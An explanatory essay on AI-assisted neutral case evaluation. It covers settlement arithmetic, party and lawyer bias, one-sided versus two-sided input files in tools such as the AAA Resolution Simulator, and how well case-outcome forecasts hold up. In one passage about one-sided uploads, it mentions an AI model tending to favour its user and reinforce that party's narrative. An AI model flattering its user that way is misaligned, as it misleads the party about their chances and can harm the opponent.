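# What an AI Neutral Case Evaluator Should Tell Each Side of a Dispute

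## What a neutral evaluator does and why disputes fail to settle

In neutral case evaluation, a neutral person or AI system, called the evaluator, hears both sides of a dispute early and tells them how a court or arbitrator would probably decide it. The claimant is the side that makes the claim, and the respondent is the side that answers it. The evaluator's opinion is not binding. It centers on a forecast, which can be the probability that the claimant will win, an amount of money, or both.

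Experienced lawyers have done most neutral evaluation so far, but AI systems now do parts of it. Researchers in Mexico City have given parties statistical forecasts at court hearings, and other systems write the decision that a simulated arbitrator would reach. Most of the difficulties come from the parties and their money rather than the software, so it makes sense to start with human evaluators.

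An arbitrator, unlike an evaluator, decides the case. The parties have usually agreed in advance to obey the decision, and a court will enforce it against a party who refuses. A mediator does not decide the case, and one who only helps the parties talk does not predict the outcome either. The federal trial court in San Francisco, the Northern District of California, offers both evaluation and mediation. Under its *ADR Local Rules* (ADR is alternative dispute resolution), a mediator "generally does not give an overall evaluation of the case". The two roles can still overlap, since a mediator may probe the weak points in each side's legal position and an evaluator may help with settlement talks if the parties ask. The court also offers a non-binding form of arbitration, although "arbitration" on its own nearly always means the binding kind.

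### One evaluation session

The San Francisco court has run evaluations since the 1980s. Its judges made the program permanent in 1988, after expanding a trial run to 100 cases, according to FindLaw's *Judician Strategies for Resolving IP Cases Without Trial*. A typical session there goes roughly as follows.

A judge refers the case, and court staff appoint an evaluator, a lawyer with at least 15 years in practice and expertise in the subject of the suit. At least seven days before the session, each side sends the evaluator a written statement and serves it on the other side. The statement gives that side's view of liability and damages, describes the key evidence, and includes copies of important documents, such as the contract or medical reports. Neither side may talk to the evaluator alone, except about scheduling, until the evaluator has put the evaluation in writing and all parties have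 agreed to private contact.

The parties have to attend in person with the lawyers who would try the case. Each side presents its claims or defenses, for 15 to 30 minutes in the program's original design. The rules of evidence do not apply, and there is no cross-examination or recording. The evaluator looks for points on which the parties agree, then leaves the room to write an evaluation. It covers the strengths and weaknesses of each side's case, the reasoning behind that assessment and, where feasible, the likelihood of liability and a dollar range for damages.

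After writing the evaluation, the evaluator offers to present it, and any one party can insist on hearing it. If all the parties agree, they can negotiate before hearing it. The trial judge never sees the evaluation, and a party who dislikes it can ignore it and continue the lawsuit. The Northern District of California's public guide, *Early Neutral Evaluation (ENE)*, lists a "reality check" for clients and lawyers among the goals and adds that settlement is not the major one.

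### The settlement arithmetic

Going to trial is expensive, and both sides can usually see that. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) cites a study of asbestos suits in which only 37 cents of every dollar spent by the two sides reached the claimants. Most cases end without a trial. Shavell (2026), in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, puts the share at about 90 percent in US state courts and over 99 percent in federal courts, but warns that these figures overstate the settlement rate because claimants drop some cases and judges dismiss others. Still, some disputes that would be cheaper to settle go to trial, and many others settle only after the parties have spent much of the money that an early settlement would have saved.

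The standard account compares two sums: the least the claimant would accept and the most the respondent would pay. Danzon and Lillard, in *Settlement Out of Court*, a study of medical malpractice claims, credit it to Landes, Gould and Posner, among others. Call the award J. Let p_c be the chance of winning that the claimant gives the claimant's own case, and p_r the chance that the respondent gives it. C_c and C_r are the costs that each side would still have to pay to see the case through. Then:

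- The claimant accepts no less than p_c·J − C_c, the expected award minus the cost of getting it.
- The respondent pays no more than p_r·J + C_r, the expected award plus the cost of fighting it.

Any sum between the two leaves both sides better off, by their own lights, than going on. These sums make up the settlement range. It exists only if the claimant's minimum is no higher than the respondent's maximum, which rearranges to

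(p_c − p_r)·J ≤ C_c + C_r

The left side is the disagreement between the parties, in dollars. The right side is the total they would save by settling now. If they agree about the odds, the left side is zero and a settlement range always exists. In Shavell's model, both sides know that the claimant would win $100,000 at trial and that the trial would cost the claimant $30,000 and the defendant $40,000, so any settlement from $70,000 to $140,000 suits them both. No case with a credible claim goes to trial in that model unless something goes wrong with the parties' beliefs or information.

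Now suppose a dispute is over $100,000 and each side faces $15,000 in further costs. The claimant puts its chance of winning at 80%, while the respondent puts the claimant's chance at 40%. The claimant will accept no less than $80,000 − $15,000 = $65,000, and the respondent will pay no more than $40,000 + $15,000 = $55,000, so no settlement is acceptable to both. Their estimates of the claim's value differ by $40,000, but settling would save them only $30,000 combined. They therefore continue the dispute, and neither is being stubborn or irrational given what each believes.

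Suppose an evaluator then forecasts a 55% chance for the claimant, and each side moves halfway toward it. The claimant comes down to 67.5% and now wants at least $52,500. The respondent comes up to 47.5% and will now pay up to $62,500. Both would accept a settlement between those amounts, although their forecasts are still 20 points apart. They can settle without agreeing with the evaluator or each other as long as their forecasts are within 30 points, because the $30,000 saved in costs offsets a gap of that size.

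Timing matters because only future costs affect what each side will accept or pay. If the same evaluation arrives after each side has spent $10,000 of its $15,000, the claimant at 67.5% will accept no less than $62,500 and the respondent at 47.5% will pay no more than $52,500, so no settlement range remains. This is a good reason to evaluate early.

The gap between the two sides also depends on who pays the legal fees. The example assumes that each side pays its own costs whatever the result, which *The Effects of Fee Shifting on the Settlement Rate* calls the American rule. Under the British rule, the loser pays both sides' costs. Before any evaluation, the claimant would then want at least $74,000 (an 80% chance of $100,000, less a 20% chance of owing $30,000), and the respondent would offer at most $52,000 (a 40% chance of owing $130,000). The gap grows from $10,000 to $22,000 because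 each side thinks the other will probably pay the costs.

The formulas assume risk neutrality, so they treat a 55% chance of $100,000 as worth exactly $55,000. *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (Shavell, 2003) starts from the same assumption, but a claimant who cannot afford to lose would accept less. The formulas also attribute all the disagreement to the odds, when parties often disagree about the amount as well. Finally, a settlement range doesn't guarantee a settlement, because two parties with $10,000 to divide between them can still fail to agree on how to split it.

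### Why the two beliefs diverge

The parties' estimates differ partly because each side knows things the other does not. Shavell names this asymmetric information as a separate cause of failed settlements. Exchanging written statements reduces it somewhat, but the parties' estimates also differ when both have read the same papers, and the lawyers who advise them are prone to a related error.

Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, followed 481 US lawyers in 44 states, each with a case due for trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer named a minimum goal for the case and estimated the probability of reaching or exceeding it. The average estimate was 64%, and 57% of the lawyers reached their goals. The gap was modest, but accuracy varied with confidence. Lawyers who put their chances between 46% and 65% were about right, and those who gave lower estimates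 were too pessimistic. Lawyers who put their chances at 86% or more succeeded only 70% of the time, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*.

In civil cases, claimants' lawyers were more overconfident than respondents' lawyers. Both groups gave an average confidence of 65%, but the claimants' lawyers reached their goals in 52% of cases and the respondents' lawyers in 63%. An evaluator who assumes that both sides are equally overconfident may therefore be wrong about one of them.

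Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were as overconfident as those with fewer. One reason may be that the lawyers did not seem to recognize when they had missed their goals. Asked afterwards, 66% reported that they had met their goal, and two thirds of those who had actually fallen short were pleased with the outcome. To try to reduce overconfidence, the researchers asked 212 of the lawyers to list reasons they might fail before giving a probability. Their average confidence was identical to that of the 269 lawyers who gave a probability straight away.

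These numbers measure whether lawyers reach targets they chose themselves, not whether they win. Lawyers also choose their cases, and a lawyer may represent claimants because she already finds their arguments persuasive. To test whether the role itself causes optimism, researchers have to assign the sides at random.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, ran an experiment with 98 business students in 49 pairs. Everyone read the same 27-page file about a collision between a car and a motorcycle, in which the injured rider was suing for $100,000. One student in each pair was randomly assigned to be the claimant and the other the respondent. Each privately predicted what a judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy, and then the pair had 30 minutes to settle while legal fees mounted. In 26 of the pairs, claimants predicted awards $21,783 higher, on average,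 than respondents did, and nine pairs (35%) failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, students had to write down the weaknesses in their own case before predicting. The average difference shrank to $4,676, and one pair (4%) failed to settle. As the arithmetic leads one to expect, predictions across both groups differed less in pairs that settled ($6,562 on average) than in pairs that did not ($41,800).

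*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) traces the bias to selective evaluation of information, in which people give more weight to the evidence that favors their side. Warning people about the bias does little to reduce it. In earlier experiments by the same group, participants who learned of the bias expected to see it in their opponents but thought themselves immune.

Law students arguing a point of law do no better. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports a classroom exercise in which 391 students took part in mock Supreme Court arguments of an insider-trading case. In each group of three, one student argued for the government, one argued for the accused trader, and one acted as the justice. Afterwards, each student predicted who would win in the real court. Half of the students who had argued for the government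 predicted it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the trader. In most of the classes, students had known their side for 40 minutes or less. Reminding some students before they predicted that they were now giving an opinion as neutral observers had no detectable effect, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest one. Of the justices, who had heard both sides and argued for neither, 40% predicted a government win. This gives some support for asking someone without a side, although nobody knows what the right answer was.

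The effect is probably smaller outside these classrooms than the most striking numbers suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated a 1995 experiment from the same research program, in which some participants learned their side before reading the file and others only afterwards. Knowing one's side first again made settlement less frequent, but by much less than in the original, and their Bayesian analysis somewhat favored no effect at all. They still judged the replication a success because self-serving weighing of the arguments explained the drop they saw. The direction of the effect therefore looks reliable, but the $20,000 gap does not.

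In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) gave the motorcycle file, with the sums raised by half for inflation, to 468 law students acting as counsel. They asked the students what the judge would award and what would be a fair settlement. Claimants' counsel put the judge's award $8,172 higher than respondents' counsel did, a difference on the edge of statistical significance, and put the fair settlement $16,351 higher. Listing the weaknesses of their own case eliminated the first difference but barely changed the second. An evaluator's forecast addresses only the judge's award. A claimant can accept that a judge would probably award $50,000 and still refuse to settle for that amount because it seems unjust, which the settlement arithmetic doesn't take into account.

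Listing weaknesses worked on students but failed on practicing lawyers, which remains puzzling. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues plausibly suggest that people resist correction more when they have invested in a real case. The exercises also differed. Stark and Milyavsky, who had the original materials, quote a longer version of the 1997 prompt that also told participants that claimants' figures typically ran $20,000 above respondents', so students could have adjusted their numbers accordingly. Either way, a lawyer with a live case and a fee at stake is unlikely to become less overconfident by listing weaknesses, and this is the main argument for getting an outsider's opinion.

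### Correcting a party and pushing it

An outsider's opinion can open a settlement range even if it is wrong. In the $100,000 example, the 55% forecast opened a range because both sides moved halfway toward it, and the calculation did not depend on whether the forecast was accurate.

| Forecast that both sides hear | Claimant's minimum | Respondent's maximum | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
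| 40% | $45,000 | $55,000 | $50,000 |
| 55% | $52,500 | $62,500 | $57,500 |
| 70% | $60,000 | $70,000 | $65,000 |

Moving both parties halfway toward any common figure cuts their disagreement from 40 points to 20, so every forecast in the table produces a range $10,000 wide. Each ten-point increase in the forecast raises the middle of that range by $5,000, at the respondent's expense. If the true chance is 55% and the evaluator announces 70%, the case may settle just as easily, but the respondent will probably overpay and never find out. A high settlement rate is therefore poor evidence that an evaluator forecasts well.

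It also matters which side heeds the forecast. If the claimant moves halfway toward 55% and the respondent ignores the forecast, the settlement range runs from $52,500 to $55,000. The case can settle, but only the claimant has made a concession. An evaluator who wanted only to settle cases would do best to press whichever side gives way more easily. The San Francisco rules guard against some of this by barring the evaluator from private contact with the parties until the opinion is written. But other people can later use the written opinion to press a party to settle. *In re Prohibition ENE*, an opinion by Magistrate Judge Brazil of the same court, deals with a complaint that one side's lawyers had passed the evaluator's assessment to the judge running a later settlement conference. The current rules permit disclosure in a later confidential settlement proceeding, so a party who did badly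 in the evaluation may have to contend with it again there.

Settlement is also not always desirable. Shavell points out that respondents who settle pay less than they would have paid at trial, which can weaken the incentive to avoid causing harm, although the prospect of settlement also lets some claimants bring suits they could not otherwise afford. For the parties themselves, an accurate view of the case matters either way. A claimant with an 80% belief and a 55% case needs to hear about the gap before spending another $15,000, and a respondent at 40% needs to hear it just as much. But anything an evaluator says to correct a party's belief will also change what that party is willing to accept or pay. Some mediators conclude that a neutral should give no opinion at all. For parties who do want one, from a lawyer or an AI system, the question is what the evaluator can tell each side to move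 its belief toward the evidence but not past it.

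## What the evaluator reads: one side's file or both

An evaluator can weigh only the evidence it receives. In the San Francisco program, each side serves its written statement on the other, so if the claimant leaves out an awkward letter, the respondent can supply it. Some AI tools read a file from one party, some read files from both, and some replace the file with a short questionnaire about the facts.

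The choice affects the forecast even when the system favors neither side. In the $100,000 dispute, suppose the claimant's papers alone support a 75% chance of winning, or odds of 3 to 1. The respondent has an inspection report of a kind found 2.5 times as often in similar cases that claimants lose as in those they win. With the report included, the odds are divided by 2.5, which gives 1.2 to 1, or about 55%. An evaluator that reads only the claimant's papers will forecast 75%, even if its reasoning is sound.

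That forecast would do little to help the parties settle. A claimant who began at 80% and moves halfway toward 75% still wants at least $62,500. The respondent has heard nothing new and will still pay no more than $55,000.

### A file from one side

The American Arbitration Association (2026), or AAA, a large private provider of arbitration and mediation, announced its Resolution Simulator on March 4. The tool writes the decision that an arbitrator might reach in a dispute, and the AAA designed it for use by one party, whose lawyers might want to plan a negotiation or adjust a client's expectations. The product page, the American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator*, lists four steps:

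1. The party uploads claims, counterclaims, evidence and legal authority. It can upload position statements for both sides.
2. The AI summarizes the material and lists the issues. The party edits the summaries and issues if it thinks they need it, then approves them.
3. The party receives an analysis of each issue, with citations to the documents.
4. The system writes a non-binding simulated decision.

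No human arbitrator reviews the result.

It is unclear whether the tool is running yet. The March announcement described a launch for construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone, while the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi reported that commercial disputes would qualify too. The law firm Dechert later expected the tool in June. On August 11 the AAA was still promising to open it that month for documents-only commercial and construction cases, excluding international disputes and "payer-provider" disputes, which are typically between health insurers and medical providers. The AAA does not appear to have confirmed since then that the tool is open.

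The American Arbitration Association (AAA) calls its Simulator "neutral by design". *Resolution Simulator* (2026), its one-page overview, explains that the system takes what a single party submits for both sides and evaluates it "through a balanced, analytical lens". The system may well be neutral in how it treats that record. But one party chose the documents, stated the opponent's arguments and corrected the AI's account of both. The AAA also points to its governance of the tool's design, testing and use. That governance is useful, but it can't supply a document that the user left out.

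The editing step matters as much as the upload. Suppose a builder claims $100,000 for extra work, and the owner's best defense is that the builder never gave the written notice the contract requires. The AI's summary lists notice as an issue. The builder remembers discussing the work with the owner on site, so he edits the summary to say that the owner knew about the work and approved it. He believes this, but the analysis now treats a disputed fact as agreed. An owner who saw the same summary would have changed it back.

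How much the user has to write on the opponent's behalf depends on when they use the tool. The AAA promotes the Simulator mainly for use before filing, though it also allows for use during an arbitration. Before filing, there is no formal answer from the other side, so the user has to reconstruct one from letters and emails. Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine?*, a commentary on this kind of tool, assumes that an arbitration has already begun and that the user can upload the opponent's real submissions. These would make the forecast much more useful, but the user would still be the only person checking the AI's summary of them.

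There is a decent case for the one-sided design. The result goes to the user's own lawyers, and a flattering forecast could lead the user into a losing arbitration, so the user has good reason to be honest. The user can also upload a damaging document that it would never show the other side. The tool is quick and easy to use because the user needs nobody's permission.

But an honest party can still be biased. The business students in the motorcycle experiment also had good reason to be accurate, and their predictions still favored their own side. A claimant who tries to state the respondent's case fairly will probably state it too weakly without noticing. Wolters Kluwer warns that the AI may then reinforce the submitting party's narrative, and a model's tendency to favor its user could make this worse. The forecast is supposed to correct the party's overconfidence, but it relies on a record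 that party prepared.

The system's training may add to the problem. The AAA trained the Simulator on its own case data and awards, and arbitrators normally write awards after both sides have argued. A system that has learned from contested records may treat an uncontested one as stronger than it is. Developers could correct for this by training on one-sided files paired with the eventual results, but nothing in the AAA's description suggests they have.

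A law firm could reduce the bias by asking a colleague who has not worked on the case to write the respondent's statement. The colleague might come to believe in the assigned side as quickly as the students in the mock Supreme Court exercise did, which would be useful here. But the colleague still wouldn't have evidence that only the respondent holds, such as the inspection report.

### Files from both sides

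SCC Express, a service of the SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm, gives both parties a human lawyer's assessment of their dispute within 21 days. The institute's *SCC Express Rules* (2023) require all parties to consent, either in their contract or after the dispute begins. The requesting party sends a summary of the dispute, the issues it wants assessed, and the facts and law it relies on. The institute forwards these to the other side, which usually has five days to answer and can add related issues, according to the institute's *Guidelines to the SCC Rules for Express Dispute Assessment* (2023). Once the parties have paid, the institute tries to appoint the lawyer, called the Neutral, within 48 hours.

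The Neutral meets the parties, summarizes the issues and can tell each side which facts it still needs to address. A Neutral who notices a gap in the record can ask the party most likely to have the missing document. The rules also forbid the parties to use what they learn during the evaluation in a later case, so they have less reason to hold documents back. At the end, both sides receive the same written findings with reasons. The findings are binding only if the parties agree. A party who doubts the Neutral's impartiality can challenge the appointment, but Wolters Kluwer notes that nobody can challenge the Simulator's output in the same way.

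The record is still thin. The requesting party may have prepared for months, while the other side has about five days to respond. The Neutral can restrict witness statements and oral testimony, and the SCC Arbitration Institute concedes that in a complex or fact-heavy dispute there may be time for only a surface-level review. The service is also expensive, since the parties normally split a fixed cost of €29,000 and pay their own lawyers as well. The fixed cost is about as much as the $30,000 the two sides in the example would save by settling, so SCC Express makes sense only for larger disputes.

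SCC Express can become one-sided too. If a party agreed to it in the contract but later refuses to take part, the other can go ahead alone and pay the whole cost. The institute still sends the absent party every communication and the findings. That party has had a chance to answer, which a Simulator user's opponent may never get. But the Neutral still has to work from one side's papers.

The AAA's AI Arbitrator also takes files from both sides. It leads to a binding award, but is a useful comparison because the Simulator uses the same method of reasoning. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports that the AAA trained the AI Arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards and offers it for low-value, two-party construction disputes. Both parties must opt in, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page. Each submits its arguments, evidence and legal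 authority, and checks that the AI has summarized them correctly. The AI then summarizes the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues, and both parties can comment on the summary.

After that the parties see nothing until the award. The AI analyzes the key issues and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and issues. The parties see less of the AI's reasoning than a Simulator user does, but each has had the chance to correct the other's version of the facts. The AAA could measure how much this matters by running a finished case through the Simulator twice, once with only the claimant's papers and once with only the respondent's, and comparing both results with the award.

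A service gets started more slowly when both parties must agree to use it. The AI Arbitrator had not issued its first award as of March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). People in a dispute seldom agree to try a new kind of procedure, so a tool that requires only one party will probably find users sooner.

An evaluator that used court filings could start with both sides' papers with almost no extra work, since both sides file them anyway. In Singapore's Small Claims Tribunals, people represent themselves in disputes over sums up to S$20,000, or S$30,000 if both sides consent. A generative AI tool there summarizes both sides' cases for the parties and the magistrate. It has been open to the public since December 2, 2025, according to Mothership's *Making small claims at S'pore State Courts* (2025). The tool sets out each side's position and evidence and the issues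 between them. It is not designed to give case-specific legal advice, according to the Singapore Judiciary's *New Generative AI-powered Case Summarisation Tool to Help Small Claims Tribunals Users*, and it gives no forecast.

### A questionnaire instead of a file

Singapore also has a public forecasting tool, Motor Accident Claims Online, which its courts built with the Singapore Academy of Law. *The Outcome Simulators*, its introductory page, describes two parts. The Liability Simulator indicates whether one side was wholly at fault for an accident or both share the blame. The Quantum Simulator uses the type of injury, its severity and the recovery to estimate damages for pain and suffering. Both simulators rely entirely on what the user enters.

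The questions are multiple choice and take about five minutes for liability and ten for damages, according to ValueChampion's *A Comprehensive Guide On What To Do*. The tool covers only accidents between two parties. It leaves out vehicle repairs, medical expenses and loss of future earnings, so a driver could be badly wrong to treat its figure as the value of the whole claim.

Fixed questions have an advantage over an uploaded file because both drivers answer the same ones and neither gains by writing more persuasively. Neither can leave out an awkward issue either, because the designers chose the issues in advance. But the evaluator treats a multiple-choice answer as settled fact, even when the other driver disputes it. If each driver sincerely believes that the other ran a red light, each will enter that version and may come away expecting to win. Both results can follow correctly from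 the answers, and the drivers may end up further from agreement than before.

A simple check is to run the questionnaire again with the other driver's answers. If the result flips, the case depends on whose account of the traffic light a judge would believe, which no questionnaire can settle.

Australia's amica, an online service for separating couples, collects information from both sides. One partner signs up and invites the other, and each enters information, as amica's *A smart and simple way to separate* explains. Canny (2021), who led the project, writes in *Can AI help resolve family law disputes?* that the answers become proposed statements, which the other partner can discuss and agree to. Either partner can upload documents to support a figure such as the value of an asset. Amica suggests how to divide the couple's property, which is not quite a forecast of a judgment, though it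 takes into account the courts' usual approach, among other things. Canny writes that the AI also considers what similar couples commonly agree.

A sample screen in amica's *Fairly divide up your money and property* shows a suggested split of 45% ($450,000) for the user and 55% ($550,000) for a former partner called Sam. The user can accept the suggestion and send it to Sam for agreement, or propose a different split and give reasons. If both partners reject the suggestion and propose a split 20% or more away from it, they can't use amica to finalize their agreement.

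A one-sided version, amica one, takes 15 to 30 minutes and requires only a postcode, according to amica (2023). The user enters their own finances and an estimate of their former partner's. In the sample figures, the couple's property totals $1,000,000. If the estimate misses a $200,000 retirement account in Sam's name, the true total is $1,200,000, and the same 45% is worth $540,000 instead of $450,000. Even with a good algorithm, the user would be negotiating from a figure $90,000 too low.

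People evidently want the one-sided version. More than 5,000 had used it to get a suggested division without inviting their former partner, according to South Australia's Legal Services Commission. The site then encourages them to send the invitation. It seems right to treat a one-sided result this way, as a rough first estimate before the other person has corrected the figures.

### What to disclose about the inputs

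A one-sided forecast can still be worth having. A claimant deciding whether to spend another $15,000 may have no way to get the respondent's papers first. But the claimant needs to know what the forecast rests on, and so does anyone else who later reads it. For the builder's claim, the evaluator could put something like this at the top of the decision:

> The builder supplied every document and wrote the summary of the owner's position. Nobody has asked the owner to respond. The builder changed the description of one issue, written notice. The original wording appears below. Two emails mention an inspection report that is not in the file.

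The edit is worth recording because a reader can't otherwise tell the AI's reading of the documents from the user's. If the user ran the case several times, the evaluator should state how many times and what changed between runs, since a party who tries five versions and keeps the best has learned little about its chances. These details belong on the decision, not in the terms of use, because a party may show the decision to a weaker opponent as a reason to give in.

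Missing documents are harder to report. An AI system can detect one only if something else in the file points to it, such as a reply to a letter that nobody uploaded or a contract clause that requires a certificate. It should therefore not present its list of gaps as complete.

The evaluator should also explain why a point has gone unanswered. A respondent in SCC Express who leaves just one allegation unanswered may have no good answer to it, or may have run out of time. In a Simulator file, the same silence is not evidence of anything if nobody asked about the point. A questionnaire has no place for objections, so a report based on one should list the answers it relied on and mark any that the other side disputes or has never seen.

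Disclosure alone may not change much. In the bargaining experiments, telling people about their own bias did little to reduce it, and readers can easily skip a sentence about missing evidence when a favorable decision follows it. It would help to give numbers for the gap where the evidence allows, such as about 75% on the present file but about 55% if the inspection report supports the owner. The builder then knows which document to ask for before spending the $15,000.

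## How case outcomes are forecast and how accurate the forecasts are

The evaluator forecasts the outcome from a file supplied by one side or both. AI systems do this in three main ways. Each kind of system learns from different things and so makes different mistakes, as the builder's $100,000 claim for extra work done without written notice shows.

### Three ways to forecast a case

To build a statistical model, researchers put several thousand finished cases in a table, with a row for each case and columns for facts such as the type of claim, the amount, whether each party is a person or a company, and who won. Software then works out how much each fact raises or lowers the odds of winning. Suppose claimants won half of the past construction claims, so the starting odds are 1 to 1. If a signed contract multiplies the odds by 1.5 and a missing notice multiplies them by 0.4, the builder's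 odds are 0.6 to 1, or about a 38% chance of winning. The forecasts in Mexico City came from a model of this general kind. Such a model treats every case consistently, but it can use only the facts in the table. If no column records whether an owner approved the work in conversation, the builder's best argument has no effect on his forecast.

A text classifier forecasts outcomes from the words of a case description, so researchers don't have to choose which facts to record. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. The software broke each case description into runs of three words, kept the 5,000 most common, and gave each run a weight for every possible outcome, so that the totals matched the known results as closely as possible. To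 forecast a new claim, it adds up the weights of the phrases in the description. This can pick up facts that nobody thought to code. But it relies only on which phrases tend to accompany which results, so an inspection report with unusual wording would have almost no effect on the forecast. Even so, *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) found that counting words ranked human rights cases about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did.

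A language model can forecast an outcome without a table of past results. The user gives it the file and asks who would win, and it works through the issues and writes a reasoned answer, drawing on the statutes, judgments and commentary in its training text. Of the three methods, only this one can follow the argument that the owner gave up the right to written notice by approving the work on site. But it has no reliable count of how often this court accepts that argument. Developers can supply some of this information. For example, Tamura (2026), in *Learning Dispute Structure for Settlement Prediction in Financial ADR*, gave GPT-5 the five most similar past disputes and their outcomes.

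The reasons a model writes may also not be the ones that produced its answer. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders can't check this for OpenAI's models because the company does not release their internal reasoning.

### Early results and leaked answers

In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues trained a text classifier on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. It correctly identified whether a state had violated the claimant's rights 79% of the time, in a sample where guessing would score 50%. A year later Daniel Katz and colleagues published a statistical model of the US Supreme Court, built on coded facts about cases from 1816 to 2015. Stiglitz (2026) reports in *The Predictable Court* that the model correctly predicted 70% of case outcomes and 72% of the justices' votes.

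The human rights result has a weakness that much of the later research shares. The classifier worked from judgments that the court wrote after deciding each case. A judge who has ruled against the builder is likely to write that he "failed to give notice", where a neutral account would say that the parties disagree about whether he had to. A classifier that gives weight to "failed to" is relying on wording shaped by the outcome it is supposed to predict. Masha Medvedeva and colleagues made this criticism in 2023, arguing that many studies of "prediction" only sort finished decisions by outcome. In an earlier experiment, they had used documents written before the human rights court ruled, and the scores dropped. Watson and colleagues point out that some of the drop may be because early documents also leave out facts that emerge later.

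Watson and colleagues measured the leak directly, using short case summaries that a language model had drawn from 13,253 tribunal judgments with instructions to leave out the result. Reviewers still found clues to the result in 289 of 1,128 test claims, about a quarter. The researchers scored forecasts of win, loss or other on macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights each outcome equally, however rare. Always guessing "loss", the most common result, would score only about 0.22. The best classifier scored 0.62, and two specialists in employment law who read the same summaries scored about 0.51. A second classifier, which used only 200 phrases that hint at the result, such as "claimant failed to", scored 0.56, higher than the specialists.

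When the researchers removed those 200 phrases and retrained the classifier, its score barely changed. They conclude that it can find legally meaningful patterns without the hints. They may be right, but judges also choose which facts to mention, and deleting phrases can't undo that choice. The list of phrases was also rough, because a language model compiled it and a law professor who checked 30 of the model's labels agreed with only 53% of them.

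### Memorized cases

A language model's training data may include the outcome of the case it is asked to forecast, because judgments are public and developers train models on enormous amounts of public text. In early experiments, Raina and colleagues found that models had memorized human rights cases, especially famous ones. A model asked to forecast such a case can reproduce the known result and write reasons to fit it.

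The remedy is to test the model on cases decided after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. The tester also has to turn off web search and check that every document in the file predates the decision. Ideally, the tester records the forecasts while the cases are still pending, when there is no outcome for the model to remember or find.

The difference can be large. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), a study from outside law, tested how well language models forecast whether cancer drug trials would run to completion or stop early. It reports AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen stopped trial as riskier than a randomly chosen completed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On trials that ended after GPT-5.5's cutoff, GPT-5.5's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 and Claude's from 0.90 to 0.72, while Gemini and DeepSeek were no longer clearly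 better than chance. The later trials may have been harder to forecast, so memorization may not explain the whole drop.

Suitable cases are scarce, however, because they must be published after the model's training data ends. Raina and colleagues used judgments published from April 2025 onwards, but GPT-5.4's training data runs to the end of August 2025, so about half of the cases could be in it. A tester who waits for more cases may end up testing a model that few people still use.

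### Recent tests against a simple guess

An accuracy figure means little on its own. If claimants win 77% of cases, a program that always predicts a win for the claimant is right 77% of the time without reading anything. The table compares recent scores with that kind of guess. It includes two studies of ordinary disputes. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) covers US lawsuits, and *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) covers Indian car insurance claims and disputes over internet domain names.

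| Study | What the system forecast | Test sample | Best score | Always guessing the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lera and colleagues | Claimant wins, claimant loses, or case settles | 20,545 US civil cases | 61% | 45% |
| Pawar and colleagues | Stronger party, car insurance | 104 disputes | 80% | 66% |
| Pawar and colleagues | Fate of each demand, car insurance | Same 104 disputes | 63% | 60% |
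| Pawar and colleagues | Stronger party, domain names | 351 disputes | 73% | 67% |
| Pawar and colleagues | Fate of each demand, domain names | Same 351 disputes | 63% | 58% |
| Raina and colleagues | Whether a state violated free expression | 22 human rights cases | 82% | 77% |
| Stiglitz | Whether the US Supreme Court reverses | Fewer than 60 cases | 82% | 73% |

The study by Lera and colleagues is the largest and comes closest to an evaluator's position. Their statistical model made a new forecast at each filing, using only what was on the court record by then. It combined coded facts with the text of the filings and the results of similar earlier cases, and scored 61%, compared with 58% for coded facts alone. For about one filing in twenty, the model gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, and those forecasts were right at least 95% of the time. The extra information didn't help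 at all in the hardest cases. Forecasts also didn't become more certain as a case went on, once the researchers adjusted for hard cases lasting longer. This mildly favors early evaluation, since waiting for more filings would not have helped much. But court filings leave out some of what the parties learn about each other's evidence.

Pawar and colleagues tested three small language models from 2024. Their 80% was the best result from twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the worst was 44%. The system did best on insurance when it first rated each argument as strong or weak and then took a majority vote of the three models. On individual demands, such as a truck owner's claim for 10% interest on a late payout, the best results were only three to five points better than the simple guess. The researchers summarized the disputes from the final decisions. They removed the rulings, but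 the summaries could still reveal the outcomes, the same risk that Medvedeva and colleagues criticized.

The errors also fell mostly on one side, which is worse for an evaluator than ordinary inaccuracy. Claimants won two thirds of the domain-name disputes, but one model rated the claimant as the stronger party in all but two of them. The most balanced combination correctly identified only 31% of the respondents who went on to win.

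GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model, but in the test by Raina and colleagues it beat the simple guess by only one case with one prompt and matched it with the other two. Its errors leaned toward "violation", the usual result. Three law students also rated the quality of its reasoning, but their ratings were almost unrelated to whether the forecast was right, so a party can't judge a forecast by how well the explanation reads. In one case, the court let Turkish prison authorities withhold printouts sent to a prisoner, partly because staff could not reasonably check large numbers of them. The model missed this reason. It also treated the legality of the restriction as doubtful, although the two sides had not disputed it, because the researchers had not given the model the parties' submissions.

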